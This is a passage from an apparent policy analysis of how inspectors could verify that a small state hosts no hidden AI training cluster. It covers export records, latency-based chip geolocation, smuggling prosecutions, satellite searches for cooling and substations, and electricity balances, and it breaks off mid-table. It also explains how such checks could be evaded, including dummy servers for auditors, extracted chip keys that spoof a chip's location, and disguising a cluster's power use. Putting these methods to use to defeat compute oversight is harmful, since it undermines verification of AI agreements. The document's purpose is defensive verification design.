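Exporters must keep their sales records for several years even when the destination requires no license, and an agreement could oblige them to hand those records to inspectors. It could also ask for the information that data centers now collect about their customers. According to National Law Review, the November rule requires an exporter to obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including any ownership by companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. If a data center will not supply the information, the exporter must resolve that red flag before the sale. These files go to companies and American officials, and Washington would have to agree to share them.

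A government could try to avoid Nvidia by having a front company design an accelerator and order it from a factory in Taiwan, but another part of the rule closes this route. According to Holland & Knight, factories and packaging firms now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips, to any destination, for a designer that the United States has not approved or authorised.

In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. That gives transit states a reason to keep better records, as Malaysia had already begun to do. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for anyone who exports or tranships American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister announced that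 data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If low-capability states required the same disclosures, inspectors could compare importers' lists with the makers' lists.

Import records and supplier reports still do not establish where a chip is. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls assume someone can check the end use after sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide a way to do either. Some governments send officials to look. Under the State Department's Blue Lantern programme for arms exports, officials check buyers before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Wasil and colleagues suggest something similar for AI hardware.

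### Asking the chip where it is

A registry could list each accelerator's serial number, owner and address, and require the owner to report every transfer. Inspectors could test the registry by checking a random sample of chips instead of visiting every one. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). A failed check would show that a chip had left its registered owner, but not where it had gone.

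Such a check requires more than a visual inspection. In the largest American smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for auditors to inspect. Inspectors can check a chip's location remotely if the chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up.

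A thief who extracted the key could answer from a computer near the server while the chip worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and expect that chips would need better protection against tampering. The method is also imprecise. The area within 1,000 km of Port-au-Prince includes the Dominican Republic, Jamaica and most of Cuba, so several trusted servers would be needed to narrow down a chip's location.

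By early December 2026, US congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that the act would require makers to track where their advanced chips are and to tell the government if they suspect diversion. Nvidia had just announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking technology.

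The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking mandates potentially infeasible in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them, according to his account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm.

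The Chip Security Act would not necessarily lead to signals from chips, because the drafts also accept inspections of the buyer's premises or statements from companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which allows periodic audits and gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection to periodic audits is sound, because an owner who knows the date can bring chips back for the day. The quoted text also targets chips illegally diverted to "destinations of concern", so it might not cover chips that moved from Malaysia to Paraguay.

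In verifying that a state has no hidden cluster, location checks would mainly separate chips that respond from those that do not. Anyone hiding a cluster would disconnect it from the internet, so its chips would not respond. Many other chips would also fail to respond because they are broken, in storage or behind a firewall. The checks would still be very useful, because inspectors could rule out every chip that responds and concentrate on the serial numbers of the rest.

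### Equipment makers, data center operators and banks

Some of the other equipment a large cluster needs is easier to find in customs data than the chips are. Oil-filled transformers rated above 10,000 kVA have their own customs code (8504.23), as do non-aircraft gas turbines above 5,000 kW (8411.82). A site with 260 MW of capacity would need many such transformers, or one very large one. It would also have to shed nearly all of its power as heat, which would take roughly 50 to 130 large chillers at 2 to 5 MW each. Few manufacturers build equipment of this size, customers often wait years for delivery, and the supplier's engineers usually visit the site to install it. Inspectors could ask these firms for a list of deliveries to the country and request an explanation of each one.

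Mines, smelters and power stations buy the same transformers and turbines as large AI clusters, so an order is only a reason to ask what the equipment is for. Smaller clusters could use equipment too common to prompt that question. The 5 MW cluster for a run of 10^25 FLOP could use a transformer from the next size class down, which factories and hospitals buy. The half-megawatt cluster for 10^24 FLOP could use the kind of chiller that cools an office building. No American rule described here requires suppliers of such equipment to report to an AI inspectorate, so an agreement would have to create that duty.

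Foreign companies that run data centers in low-capability states could report on activity inside them. A cloud provider records which accelerators each customer uses, for how many hours and with what network connections, so that it can bill them. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but points out that they cover one provider at a time and leave out machines that an organisation keeps on its own premises. A company that only rents out space, power and cooling may never see what is inside its tenants' servers, but it knows how much electricity each rack uses and can tell inspectors which tenants need far more cooling than ordinary servers do. Foreign operators are easier to question than a ministry because they have licences, supplies and reputations to protect in other countries, though a government that wanted secrecy would presumably keep them out.

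Investigators can also trace payments. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware and that investigators compare the payments with customs data. They cite as a precedent the American system of suspicious activity reports, in which one bank's report in the early 2010s helped expose a bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. In the California case, prosecutors say that the accused man's company received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. The method works poorly at the bottom of the range, because the price of sixteen H100s would look to a bank like an ordinary payment for office computers. A buyer with several shell companies could also divide a larger sum into payments of that size.

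### How much has leaked

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. It based the estimate on press reports and market evidence, and there is no official count to check it against.

Criminal cases give firmer numbers for individual smuggling schemes. The largest case became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over servers worth $2.5 billion. The Russian state outlet Sputnik attributes that figure to the Justice Department. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia, with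 selling 130 current-model servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

Two American cases from late 2025 were smaller. In November the Justice Department charged four people with sending 400 A100s to China through a Florida company that posed as a real estate agency. In December it announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

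The conversions below allow these quantities to be compared with the clusters that inspectors would have to rule out. They assume eight chips per server. Where prosecutors gave only a dollar value, they use the California price of about $35,000 per H100, including its share of the server. The results are rough, especially for the Super Micro case, which probably included newer chips that provide more computing per dollar.

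| Case or estimate | Reported quantity | H100-equivalents | Training possible in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2025 | 400 A100s | 125 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| California, one order | 27 H100 servers | 216 | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Taiwan, 2026 | 130 B300 servers | 2,400 | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Texas, 2025 | $160 million | 4,600 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| California, whole scheme | $300 million | 8,500 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
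| Super Micro, 2026 | $2.5 billion | 71,000 | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| All smuggling to China in 2024, central estimate | 140,000 chips | 140,000 if all were H100s | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

A secret sponsor would need 146,000 H100s for the largest cluster considered earlier, about as many chips as smugglers are thought to have brought into China in all of 2024. A cluster for 10^26 FLOP would need a fifth as many. The chips from one order in the California scheme could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four and a half months. Records that miss this many chips are strong evidence against the largest cluster in a small country, weaker evidence against a mid-sized one, and almost no evidence against the smallest.

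In all of these cases the alleged buyers were in China, where demand for the chips is enormous and customers pay well. None involved a hidden cluster in a low-capability state, and such a state may not have access to smugglers. The cases matter mainly because they show how wrong the ledger's entries for transit countries can be. If the charges are right, thousands of chips recorded as being in Malaysia or Singapore had gone elsewhere.

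These cases also took a long time to become public. Greg Lui, the accused in the California case, allegedly shipped servers to China in 2023 and 2024, and the authorities arrested him on 1 October 2026. Investigators had bank records, emails, a purchase order and a packing list for Kuala Lumpur. One alleged accomplice had even written to a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone on to China, so a government had the correct location for those chips long before anybody was charged. In the Florida and Texas cases, less than a year passed between the last recorded shipments and a public charge or plea. Prosecutors seldom disclose what first alerted them, and they may know of a scheme well before they act in public. But a treaty inspector who learned of a diversion on the same schedule would usually be too late to stop a 100-day training run.

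Suspicions can go unresolved for even longer. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that American officials suspected Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, and that the Commerce Department drew criticism for not adding the company to its trade blacklist. Inspectors would need a way to mark such a company's holdings as doubtful before any court ruling.

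A worldwide ledger would help because it could show whether chips missing from one country had gone to another. If the unlocated chips worldwide were too few for a frontier training cluster, inspectors could rule out an undeclared one in every country at once. Current records could hardly support this. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents and the ledger was right about 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for three clusters that could each complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

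### Older chips and Chinese chips

Before October 2022, the United States did not restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to most countries, and exporters had little reason to track them after delivery. Wasil and colleagues note that states could use older chips to evade customs analysis. The least reliable figure in a ledger is therefore the opening stock, the chips a state already holds when the agreement takes effect. Inspectors could estimate it from makers' old delivery records, university and government purchases, warranty claims and second-hand dealers' books, then compare the result with the state's declaration. They should keep any difference in the ledger as uncertainty, because writing it off at the start would reward states that had stocked up beforehand.

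The age of the chips limits the danger. Completing 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would take about 920 A100s, and 10^26 would take about 92,000. A low-capability state could have collected 920 without attracting attention, but 92,000 would have cost close to a billion dollars when few governments were buying accelerators in bulk. It is harder to put an upper limit on the number of gaming cards in a state, because shops sell them to anybody and no maker knows where most of them are. Six of the best cards from 2022 match one H100 in peak speed, so a hundred would reach the sixteen-chip limit, although they are much less suited to large training runs because they have less memory and slower links to one another.

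The American record does not cover Chinese accelerators. Huawei sells its Ascend chips mostly in China, where demand exceeds supply, and the Chinese factories that make them do not apply for American licences. Exports may be small, but they are possible. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Depending on the model, those chips would have been equivalent to 1,000 to 2,400 H100s, several times the number needed to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 100 days.

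American pressure can discourage sales of Chinese accelerators, but it does not show how many are sold. In 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate American export controls, which gives buyers a motive not to disclose them. Only China can supply the makers' lists and export entries for these chips. An agreement that included the United States and China could require each to report its own accelerator exports to third countries. Each would also have good reason to look for shipments that the other had left out.

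## Searching satellite images for cooling equipment and substations

Accelerators that appear in no records still need a building, a power supply and cooling equipment, and satellites can often photograph all of these without the state's consent. Wasil and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments report and to plan its inspections. They suggest that an AI agreement could borrow the rule in the START nuclear treaties that parties must not interfere with each other's satellites.

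Analysts can use satellite images to measure a site whose address they have, or to search a territory for a site that nobody has mentioned. Nearly all public work on data centers measures known sites. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), for example, started from a list of addresses and used very detailed images to confirm that each one fell on a plausible building. It warns that some sites may be too new to appear in the available images. When a state declares no sites, inspectors have no addresses to start from, and success at measuring known sites is poor evidence that they would find an unknown one.

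### From fans to chips

Epoch AI has the most detailed public method for measuring AI data centers. Its researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news stories, other databases or social media. They then look for the exact location in images and building permits.

They sometimes find a site by scanning the images, but only after other information has narrowed the search area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site in Indiana. In Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta site in the same business park.

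Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units sit around the building or on its roof, and their fans look like rows of circles or dark holes. Backup generators, usually diesel, look like a line of rectangular boxes along the walls. A nearby substation reduces high-voltage electricity to a usable level.

Cooling equipment also gives the best clue to a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

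cooling capacity = number of units × capacity per unit

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and network)

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The ratio of IT power to the chip's rated power is 1.74 for a current Nvidia system, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power.

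One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model uses these figures to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW. Epoch AI assumes that Google's sites need at most 1.2 times their IT power in total, which puts the building's IT power between 175 and 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site. At the same ratio of chips to power, this building would hold roughly 150,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents.

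Few estimates can be checked this well. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it. That range probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned the model on the same data. They give an 80% chance that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

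Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

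An inspector would also have to guess which chips were inside. Epoch AI can infer this for a company's site from what the owner has bought, but there is no such record for a secret owner. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips uses 170 MW of IT power for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW each, compared with about 0.85 kW at Colossus 2. A 50 MW site could therefore hold between 24,000 and 59,000 H100-equivalents, even if the power estimate were exact.

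Permits would rarely help in a low-capability state. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, for which the researchers had no permits or company disclosures. They estimated its power at 221 MW from images, the cooling model and data on chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue covered 86 sites with 44% of the world total, according to *AI data centers*. The estimated share for 6 November was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–78%.

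These percentages do not measure the probability of detection, because Epoch AI has never tried to find every data center in a given area. It looks first for the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that it can miss obscure sites and may miss many below 100 MW. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses the data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. More than half of the world's AI computing power is missing from the best public catalogue, although most of the owners of that computing power are not trying to hide it.

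### Two sites that analysts already knew

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examines how far images can be trusted over a builder's own account. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, followed the construction of one data center and identified the equipment at another. The author had also worked on Epoch AI's catalogue, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method.

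The first site was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna was building a data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The study compared the company's announcements with free images from Google Earth and from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, dated May 2024 to November 2025:

| Date | Khazna's announcements | Images |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
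| October 2024 | Work has begun; opening due by the third quarter of 2025 | Disturbed ground inside a new perimeter |
| April 2025 | "Steel structures" complete; first phase due in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished |
| August 2025 | None compared | Steelwork nearly complete, with bare foundation at the eastern end |
| November 2025 | None compared | Roof well advanced |

The April image was taken 18 days before Khazna said the steel was complete, but images from late May and June still showed foundation work. According to the study, the company may have meant something else by "steel structures", and the revised completion date is much more realistic than the first.

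The May 2024 image is the most informative for someone searching without an address. It was taken five months before the announcement and shows the site as two fenced yards beside a housing development, with nothing to indicate a data center.

The second site was xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In an image from October 2025, the author identified the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The local utility had published a labeled picture that listed two of the substations at 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the second, so the author inferred another 150 MW, which matched the utility's announced plans. The author could not have made this estimate without the utility's labels. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300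 MW.

Photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane also exposed a breach of the rules at Colossus. By April 2025, they showed 35 gas turbines, although the available permits covered only 15. By October, a satellite image showed 12. The study argues that the original 35 could also have been counted from satellite images, which matters because inspectors usually cannot fly over a country without its permission.

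At Colossus 2, a newer site nearby, the claimed capacity instead exceeded the cooling visible in images. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images showed about 350 MW of cooling, against a claimed gigawatt. By August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the IT power at 946 MW.

Khazna and xAI both had reason to make their projects look bigger or further along than they were. A government with an undeclared cluster would want the opposite, so neither case shows how well analysts can assess a site whose owner is trying to make it look less significant.

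### What each sensor shows

Most of this work uses optical images, which are photographs in visible and near-infrared light. Inspectors have other sensors as well, and each trades detail against coverage:

| Sensor | Finest detail | New images | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | Every 5 days | Cleared land, large new roofs, roads | Cloud; cannot show cooling units |
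| Commercial optical | 0.3–0.5 m | On order | Fans, generators, transformers | Cloud; small area per image |
| Free radar (Sentinel-1) | About 20 m | Every 6–12 days | New structures, through cloud and at night | Hard to interpret |
| Commercial radar | Below 1 m | On order | Shape and height of buildings | Shows nothing of their purpose |
| Free thermal (Landsat) | 100 m | Every 8 days | Large warm areas | Blends a building with its surroundings |
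| Commercial thermal (HotSat-2) | 3.5 m | On order | Which equipment is giving off heat | Cloud; very short record |
| Night lights (VIIRS) | About 750 m | Every night | New activity in dark areas | Cannot separate buildings |

In the Federation's study, most equipment was identifiable at 50 cm per pixel, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers required 30 cm or better. At Sentinel-2's 10 metres per pixel, an analyst can see only that a large building exists. Ajman's plan allows about 1,000 m² of footprint per megawatt, while xAI's Colossus, built in a former appliance factory of about 73,000 m², uses about 240 m² per megawatt. At those densities, a 50 MW cluster would cover 12,000 to 50,000 m², or 120 to 500 Sentinel-2 pixels. A 5 MW cluster would cover 12 to 50 pixels, and a 0.5 MW cluster at most five.

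Radar helps most in the rainy tropics, where cloud can hide a site from optical satellites for weeks, but radar images are harder to interpret than optical ones. *Buildings Detection in VHR SAR Images Using Fully Convolution Neural Networks* (2018) tried to map buildings in detailed radar images of Berlin. The labels it generated automatically to train its model captured 78–92% of the actual building area, depending on the method, and 82–84% of what they marked as building was correct. Such a map could reveal a new hall under cloud, but analysts would still need an optical image to tell what kind of hall it was.

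Thermal infrared sensors measure heat, so they might reveal whether a building is operating as well as whether it exists. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for concealed sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run continuously. Large sites may release enough heat to detect. If Ajman ran at 100 MW, it would release about 1,000 watts per square metre of its footprint, roughly the intensity of midday sunlight. But most of that heat would leave through the cooling units, so the roof's temperature might look normal. A half-megawatt cluster would add only 50 watts per square metre to one of Landsat's 100-metre pixels, even if all its heat warmed the ground.

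There is little independent research on how well thermal search works on data centers. A prominent 2026 paper on the "data heat island effect" claimed to quantify how AI data centers warm their surroundings, but Masley calls it drastically wrong. Covering a field with roofs and asphalt makes it hotter in sunshine whether or not the buildings contain computers, and any such study has to account for this. Inspectors could partly avoid the problem by comparing night images, or by comparing the site with warehouses built at the same time.

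SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published the best-known one, a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that it shows heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that such images can confirm whether a whole site is live or only part of it. That is plausible, but the mine's location was already known and an AI cluster would show heat in the same places, so the image doesn't show that thermal imaging can find an undeclared site or tell an AI cluster from a bitcoin mine. SatVu's current satellite, HotSat-2, has been in orbit only since March 2026, and the Federation's study leaves thermal imaging to future research.

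Night-light images are too coarse to find a building in a town, but they could draw attention to a construction camp or a guarded compound in an empty region. A related product, VIIRS Nightfire, detects strong infrared emissions at night (Friedland 2025). Analysts use it to monitor flaring, the burning of waste gas at oil fields. If an operator diverted that gas to turbines for a cluster, the flame would shrink or go out. That would give inspectors a reason to examine the area, though oil companies also reduce flaring for ordinary reasons.

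### Power lines, generators and building work

A large grid connection is harder to disguise than a data hall because it needs outdoor equipment and a line to bring in electricity. The Federation's guide describes an American substation as an open grey lot with steel frames, metal bars and box-shaped transformers. Substations may be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese ones are often inside plain rectangular buildings. Power lines still have to reach these indoor substations, sometimes underground.

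The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a training session for community groups, shows how to outline a planned site and lay it over a map of transmission lines. Inspectors could do the same for every large building in a country. They would need a current map of the grid, which many poor countries do not publish. They could fill some gaps by tracing power lines in satellite images. In forest, the cleared strip beneath a high-voltage line is often visible even in images with 10-metre resolution.

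This evidence weakens quickly as the cluster gets smaller. A 50 MW site will usually need its own high-voltage substation, but an industrial estate may be able to supply 5 MW from lines it already has. According to the Federation's study, a substation beside a suspicious hall may belong to somebody else.

Rows of backup generators suggest that the owner cannot tolerate a power cut, which points to a data center. Their absence is much weaker evidence against one, because a training run can restart from a saved copy of the model. An operator who wanted to look inconspicuous could do without generators and accept some lost time.

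Inspectors have the best chance of spotting a data center while it is being built, because construction changes a large area over many months. The Federation's study lists the stages in order: site clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof and outer walls, and installation of cooling equipment and substations. Before the roof goes on, detailed images may show how many rows of racks the builders have planned for.

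At Huawei's Horinger site, crews began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. Sentinel-2 would pass over such a project about 120 times, so even if cloud obscured nine passes out of ten, inspectors would get about a dozen clear images. They would get far fewer of a converted building. xAI says it got Colossus running in a former factory in 122 days, which allows about 24 passes and, with the same cloud cover, two or three clear images, none of which would show new land being cleared.

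Satellite images sometimes show whether a finished building is operating, though the signs are faint. Coloured smears over the cooling fans helped Epoch AI conclude that buildings at Horinger were operating, as did water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. The smears appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and the fan blades move in between. The north zone of the campus lacked the cooling that AI work needs, so Epoch AI could distinguish it from the rest.

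### Searching a whole country

According to the Federation's study, analysts probably could not recognise even very large data centers without knowing where to look, because the buildings are so generic. That may be too pessimistic for a small country with few large buildings, but it does rule out simply browsing detailed images. A country of 50,000 km² contains 500 million Sentinel-2 pixels, or 200 billion pixels at 50 cm resolution, and commercial suppliers charge by the square kilometre.

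A practical search would therefore narrow down the candidate buildings in steps. Inspectors would first use free images to list every large building and mark the new ones. They would keep the buildings with a heavy grid connection or their own power station, buy detailed images of those, and have analysts look for cooling equipment. The search would end with a list of sites to visit. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to be most useful when inspectors can also visit suspect sites.

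Nobody appears to have published such a search for data centers, but people have done it for other objects. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide using images from the second quarter of 2024, and dated each one's construction as far back as 2017. It lists the work of removing false detections as one of the obstacles to making such maps, and used a simple filtering model to reduce that work. Data centers would probably be harder to filter because they look less alike from one country to the next than solar panels and turbines do.

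A smaller project came closer to the inspectors' problem because its targets were plain industrial sheds. Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes how a researcher spent about a week searching Sentinel-2 images for large livestock farms. The first version of the model repeatedly mistook solar farms for livestock farms, and other errors included isolated shops and stretches of motorway. The researcher corrected the model by adding its mistakes to the training examples and running it again.

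That approach needs relatively few examples if a general model has already learned to describe landscapes. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) provides such a description of the whole planet, designed for mapping with few labelled examples. Ai2's *AI in Satlas* describes models trained on 302 million labels that update global maps every month from Sentinel-2 images, which are difficult even for people to interpret. Inspectors could build on either, but they would first need a large and varied set of known data centers. Epoch AI's 99 sites are mostly American and mostly huge, so a detector trained on them might miss a 5 MW hall in Paraguay.

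Searching for changes in the land instead of for buildings can also miss sites. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used Sentinel-2 to track plant cover at 42 known sites and detected a construction break between 2020 and 2025 at 19 of them. Some of the others may have been built earlier, so this is not a fair measure of how many sites a search would catch. It does show that vegetation loss is an unreliable sign even when the analyst knows where to look. It would be less useful still in a desert like Ajman's, which has almost no vegetation to clear.

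### Automated detectors

Researchers judge a detector by its recall, the share of real targets it finds, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. There seem to be no published figures of either kind for data centers. The Federation's study calls automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual" because it would need a great many training images and because data centers are hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings.

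The nearest substitutes are detectors for other industrial objects. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) looked for fracking wells, with a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.90 on commercial images. On free, coarser Sentinel-2 images, recall fell only to 0.88, and its reported combined score implies a precision of about 0.92. Coarse images can evidently be enough when the target has a distinctive layout. *CI-dataset and DetDSCI methodology* (2021) developed detectors for electrical substations, which are easy to overlook because they are small. These detectors could help with the grid part of the search.

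A detector that has high precision in tests can have very low precision in a real search, because test images contain many targets and a low-capability state contains at most a few. Suppose a detector examines 50,000 areas of one square kilometre each and wrongly flags one in a thousand, producing 50 false alarms. If the country has one hidden cluster and the detector finds it, only one of the 51 alarms is correct, a precision of about 2%.

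Designers can accept many false alarms in the first step of a search and remove them in a second. *Object Detection in Satellite Imagery using 2-Step Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) used this method to find golf courses in Japan. It trained one model on 117 scenes from the Landsat 8 satellite and chose the version with the highest recall among those whose detections were right at least half the time. A second, stricter model then sorted the candidates. For a treaty, the first step would also need high recall, because the second would check only the sites that the first had flagged. The second step would probably be a human analyst with better images.

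### False alarms in a small country

To illustrate what would reach the analysts, suppose that Norvia, the fictional state whose imports left 76 H100-equivalents unexplained, covers 50,000 km², has 5 million people and hosts no hidden cluster. The counts below are assumptions, and a real country's could easily differ by a factor of two or three.

| Step | Search for a 50 MW cluster | Search for a 5 MW cluster |
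|---|---|---|
| Smallest roof considered | 10,000 m² | 1,000 m² |
| Roofs at least that large | 400 | 6,000 |
| Those with enough electricity nearby | 20 | 900 |
| Those with heavy cooling in detailed images | 3 | 40 |

At 50 MW the three remaining sites might be two factories and a crypto mine, and inspectors could look into each within weeks. At 5 MW the 40 sites might be 18 factories, 12 cold stores, six ordinary data centers and four crypto mines, all of them false alarms.

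Analysts could recognize many of the factories and cold stores from the images alone. A cold store has fans on its roof like a data center's, but it also has loading bays with lorries coming and going. A factory may have storage tanks, chimneys or heaps of raw material. If analysts identified 25 of these 30 sites this way, five would remain unexplained, and a government could still have put a cluster inside one of the 25.

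Crypto mines are harder. They often consist of long sheds or shipping containers with walls of fans, and they run day and night on specialised chips that cannot train an AI model. A mine would look the same from above if its owner replaced some of those chips with AI accelerators. The ordinary data centers are harder still. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from others at all. The analysts would therefore give inspectors a list of 15 sites: five factories or cold stores, six data centers and four mines. The inspectors would have to clear them with electricity records, customer records or visits.

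The search could also miss a real cluster. If data centers were as easy to detect as fracking wells, searching the free images would find 88% of them, and searching the detailed images would find 94% of those, or 83% overall. If the check for a nearby electricity supply wrongly discarded a tenth of the real sites, the overall figure would drop to 74%. Both figures are probably too high for a 5 MW cluster, because its layout is less distinctive than a well's, and they apply only if the owner doesn't try to conceal it.

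This kind of search is close to useless for finding the half-megawatt cluster that could complete 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The cluster needs 120 to 500 m² of floor, about as much as a large house or a small supermarket, and its cooling equipment could look like an office building's. Norvia would have hundreds of thousands of buildings big enough to hold it.

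## Reading electricity data for an unexplained load

A cluster that looks like an office or a cold store from above still needs electricity, and somebody usually meters it. Electricity records could help inspectors clear the 15 ambiguous sites that the satellite search left in Norvia. They might also expose a half-megawatt cluster that no image would reveal. But the most useful records belong to the suspected state or to a utility it controls.

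Wasil and colleagues describe two ways to monitor energy use without relying on the state's own reports. A foreign government can obtain grid data through espionage, or inspectors can install their own measuring devices. Inspectors can also use data the state publishes or agrees to share.

| Record | Who holds it | Public in poorer states? | Outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual national balance | Energy ministry | Usually, often a year or more late | International statistical agencies |
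| Hourly system load | Grid control room | Rarely | Neighbours' meters on cross-border lines |
| Substation and feeder readings | Utility | Almost never | None without espionage |
| Customers' bills | Distribution company | No | None without espionage |
| Connection requests | Utility or regulator | Sometimes, in licences and tenders | Lenders and equipment suppliers |
| Fuel deliveries | Customs, fuel companies | Totals only | Exporters' records, ship tracking |

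A government hiding a cluster could also falsify these records, but it would have to keep several of them consistent. A gas plant's reported output has to match the fuel it burned, and a dam's has to match the river's flow and the height of the water. Reported flows on each cross-border line have to match the neighbouring country's own meter readings. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use to test whether officials had exaggerated the growth. Inspectors could do the reverse and check whether reported electricity use fits the country's industry.

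Such checks protect the figure for total supply much better than the figures for where the electricity went. No foreigner reads the meters in Norvia's factories, so a ministry could attribute a cluster's consumption to a cement works or record it as losses, which nobody is billed for.

### A balance for a small grid

Inspectors can look for unbilled consumption by subtracting every known use from the total supply:

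remainder = generation + imports − exports − billed use − known unbilled use − technical losses

Technical losses are the electricity that turns into heat in wires and transformers. Engineers can estimate them from the layout of the grid. Suppose Norvia reports these figures for a year:

| Entry | GWh |
|---|---|
| Generation | 3,400 |
| Imports | +200 |
| Exports | −100 |
| Supply | 3,500 |
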